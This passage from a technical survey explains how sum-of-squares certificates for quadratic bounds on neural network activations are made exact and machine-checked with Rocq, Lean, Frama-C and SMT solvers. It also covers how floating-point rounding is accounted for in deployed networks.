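The ordinary Cholesky decomposition doesn't work in exact rational arithmetic, because it takes square roots, which are usually irrational. *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018) describes the usual substitute, the decomposition LDLᵀ, where D is diagonal and all entries of L and D are rational. If the diagonal entries of D are all nonnegative, they are the weights of a sum of squares with rational coefficients.

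Rounding is not strictly necessary. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025) notes that one could use the exact value of every floating-point number instead. But rounding to shorter fractions makes later computations faster, although even these fractions can grow very long during a decomposition.

For tight bounds λ is zero, so the guarantee no longer applies and we have to find the exact structure of the solution. For the ReLU edge, we already know that σ₀ must be a multiple of (x + 1 − 2y)², so we only need to find one positive number. If a solver returns 0.2500001, we can guess ¼ and check the identity by expanding it. When the zeros are unknown, Zuo and colleagues decompose the numerical matrix, drop its near-zero part, and then look for rational vectors close to the remaining ones. Even this can fail, because some SDPs with rational data have only irrational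 solutions.

### Machine-checked proofs

A program that checks certificates can have bugs too. Proof assistants reduce this risk by accepting a theorem only if a small, well-tested core program has verified every step.

Martin-Dorel and Roux implemented the repair in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The solver runs outside Coq. Inside Coq, a formally verified program bounds the residual and runs the floating-point Cholesky test, so the solver's errors cannot lead to a false theorem. Roux reports that the pen-and-paper proof behind this test takes six pages and the formal version takes 5,100 lines.

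On 42 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes each, the floating-point method proved 27 inequalities and none of the three false ones. A method by David Monniaux and Pierre Corbineau, which searches for exact fractions, proved 20. The floating-point method did especially well on polynomials of high degree. But the exact method proved two inequalities that the floating-point method missed, and only exact methods can be expected to prove inequalities that hold without a margin.

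Verification inside Coq was slow. For one degree-16 polynomial in three variables, it took 324 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for an unverified program that does the same checks. Most of the difference came from simulating floating-point arithmetic in software. By 2022, the method could use Coq's built-in floating-point numbers instead.

Khalife and colleagues checked their quadratic bounds for saturation in Rocq, independently of the SOS certificates. They also verified the bounds for both saturation and tanh in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Users annotate the code with the properties they want to prove, and automatic provers, in this case Z3 and Alt-Ergo, try to prove the resulting formulas.

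Zuo and colleagues produce proofs in Lean. Once they have an exact sum of squares, Lean has two tasks. It expands both sides to confirm that they are equal, and it applies standard rules, such as that squares are nonnegative, to show that the sum is never negative. They tested the whole process on 522 inequalities, with a limit of one hour each:

| Variables | Zuo and colleagues | Z3 | Maple |
|---|---|---|---|
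| 3 | 44.1% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 40.3% | 32.5% | 39.0% |
| 6 | 29.5% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 21.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |

With ten variables, the success rate fell to 11.7%. These inequalities hold for all real numbers, so they involve no regions or multipliers. Such a method could still help with a quadratic bound if the multipliers are already known exactly, because the remaining task is to show that σ₀ is a sum of squares.

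### SMT solvers for two variables

Z3 and Alt-Ergo are SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula involving arithmetic has a solution. To verify a quadratic bound, one asks the solver whether any point of the region satisfies q < 0. If the answer is no, the bound is true. If it is yes, the solver can often provide a counterexample, which an infeasible SDP does not do directly.

For a single activation function, exact algorithms for polynomial inequalities are a serious alternative to SOS. They need no margin or choice of degree, and their answer does not depend on how the region is described. Their running time can grow extremely fast with the number of variables, but here there are at most two. On a polynomial piece y = p(x), substituting for y leaves only x. A band also reduces to one variable if the coefficient of y² in q is zero or negative. For each x, q is then smallest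 at an edge of the band, so it is enough to check the two curves y = p(x) ± ε.

SOS also produces a certificate that anyone can store and check again, because it is an identity, whereas accepting an SMT solver's negative answer usually requires trust in a large program. Khalife and colleagues make an undetected error less likely by using two solvers, as well as Rocq for saturation. An SDP can also search for the coefficients of q and the multipliers at the same time. Searching for the coefficients is much harder for an SMT solver, because it must find ones that work at every point of the region.

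Z3's advantage seems limited to problems with few variables. It solved nearly all problems with three variables but only a third of those with four, and a region that describes a whole network has hundreds of variables.

### The network that actually runs

All these checks concern real numbers, even when the checking program uses floating-point arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its weighted sums and tanh values, so the pairs (x, y) it produces may lie slightly off the graph for which we proved the bound.

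We can close this gap by widening the region. Let x be the exact weighted sum of the values the previous layer computed, and suppose the computed sum differs from x by at most δ. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the output differs from tanh(x) by at most δ plus the error of the tanh routine. If we add both errors to the half-width ε of the band, a bound that holds on the wider band also holds for the deployed neuron.

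For example, suppose a neuron has 64 inputs between −1 and 1, and its weights and bias are at most 1 in absolute value. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the standard estimate gives δ ≈ 65² · 6 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00025. This is much larger than most of the approximation errors for tanh, which were around 10⁻⁶ near the origin. But the example bound (1 + y)(x − y) + 0.07 ≥ 0 still has enough slack. The wider band requires the most slack on the left tail, where it needs about 0.005 and 0.07 is available. In double precision, δ is about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

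With rounding, the ReLU equation y(y − x) = 0 no longer holds exactly. It becomes −δy ≤ y(y − x) ≤ δy, and y ≥ x becomes y ≥ x − δ. These constraints are still quadratic, but a certificate can multiply the inequalities that replace the equation only by nonnegative polynomials. The range of each neuron and the final weighted sum must also allow for rounding.

Khalife and colleagues point out that SMT-based verification can account for round-off errors, and cite their 2023 and 2025 papers verifying control programs. They leave floating-point errors in the quadratic bounds on saturation and tanh to future work.
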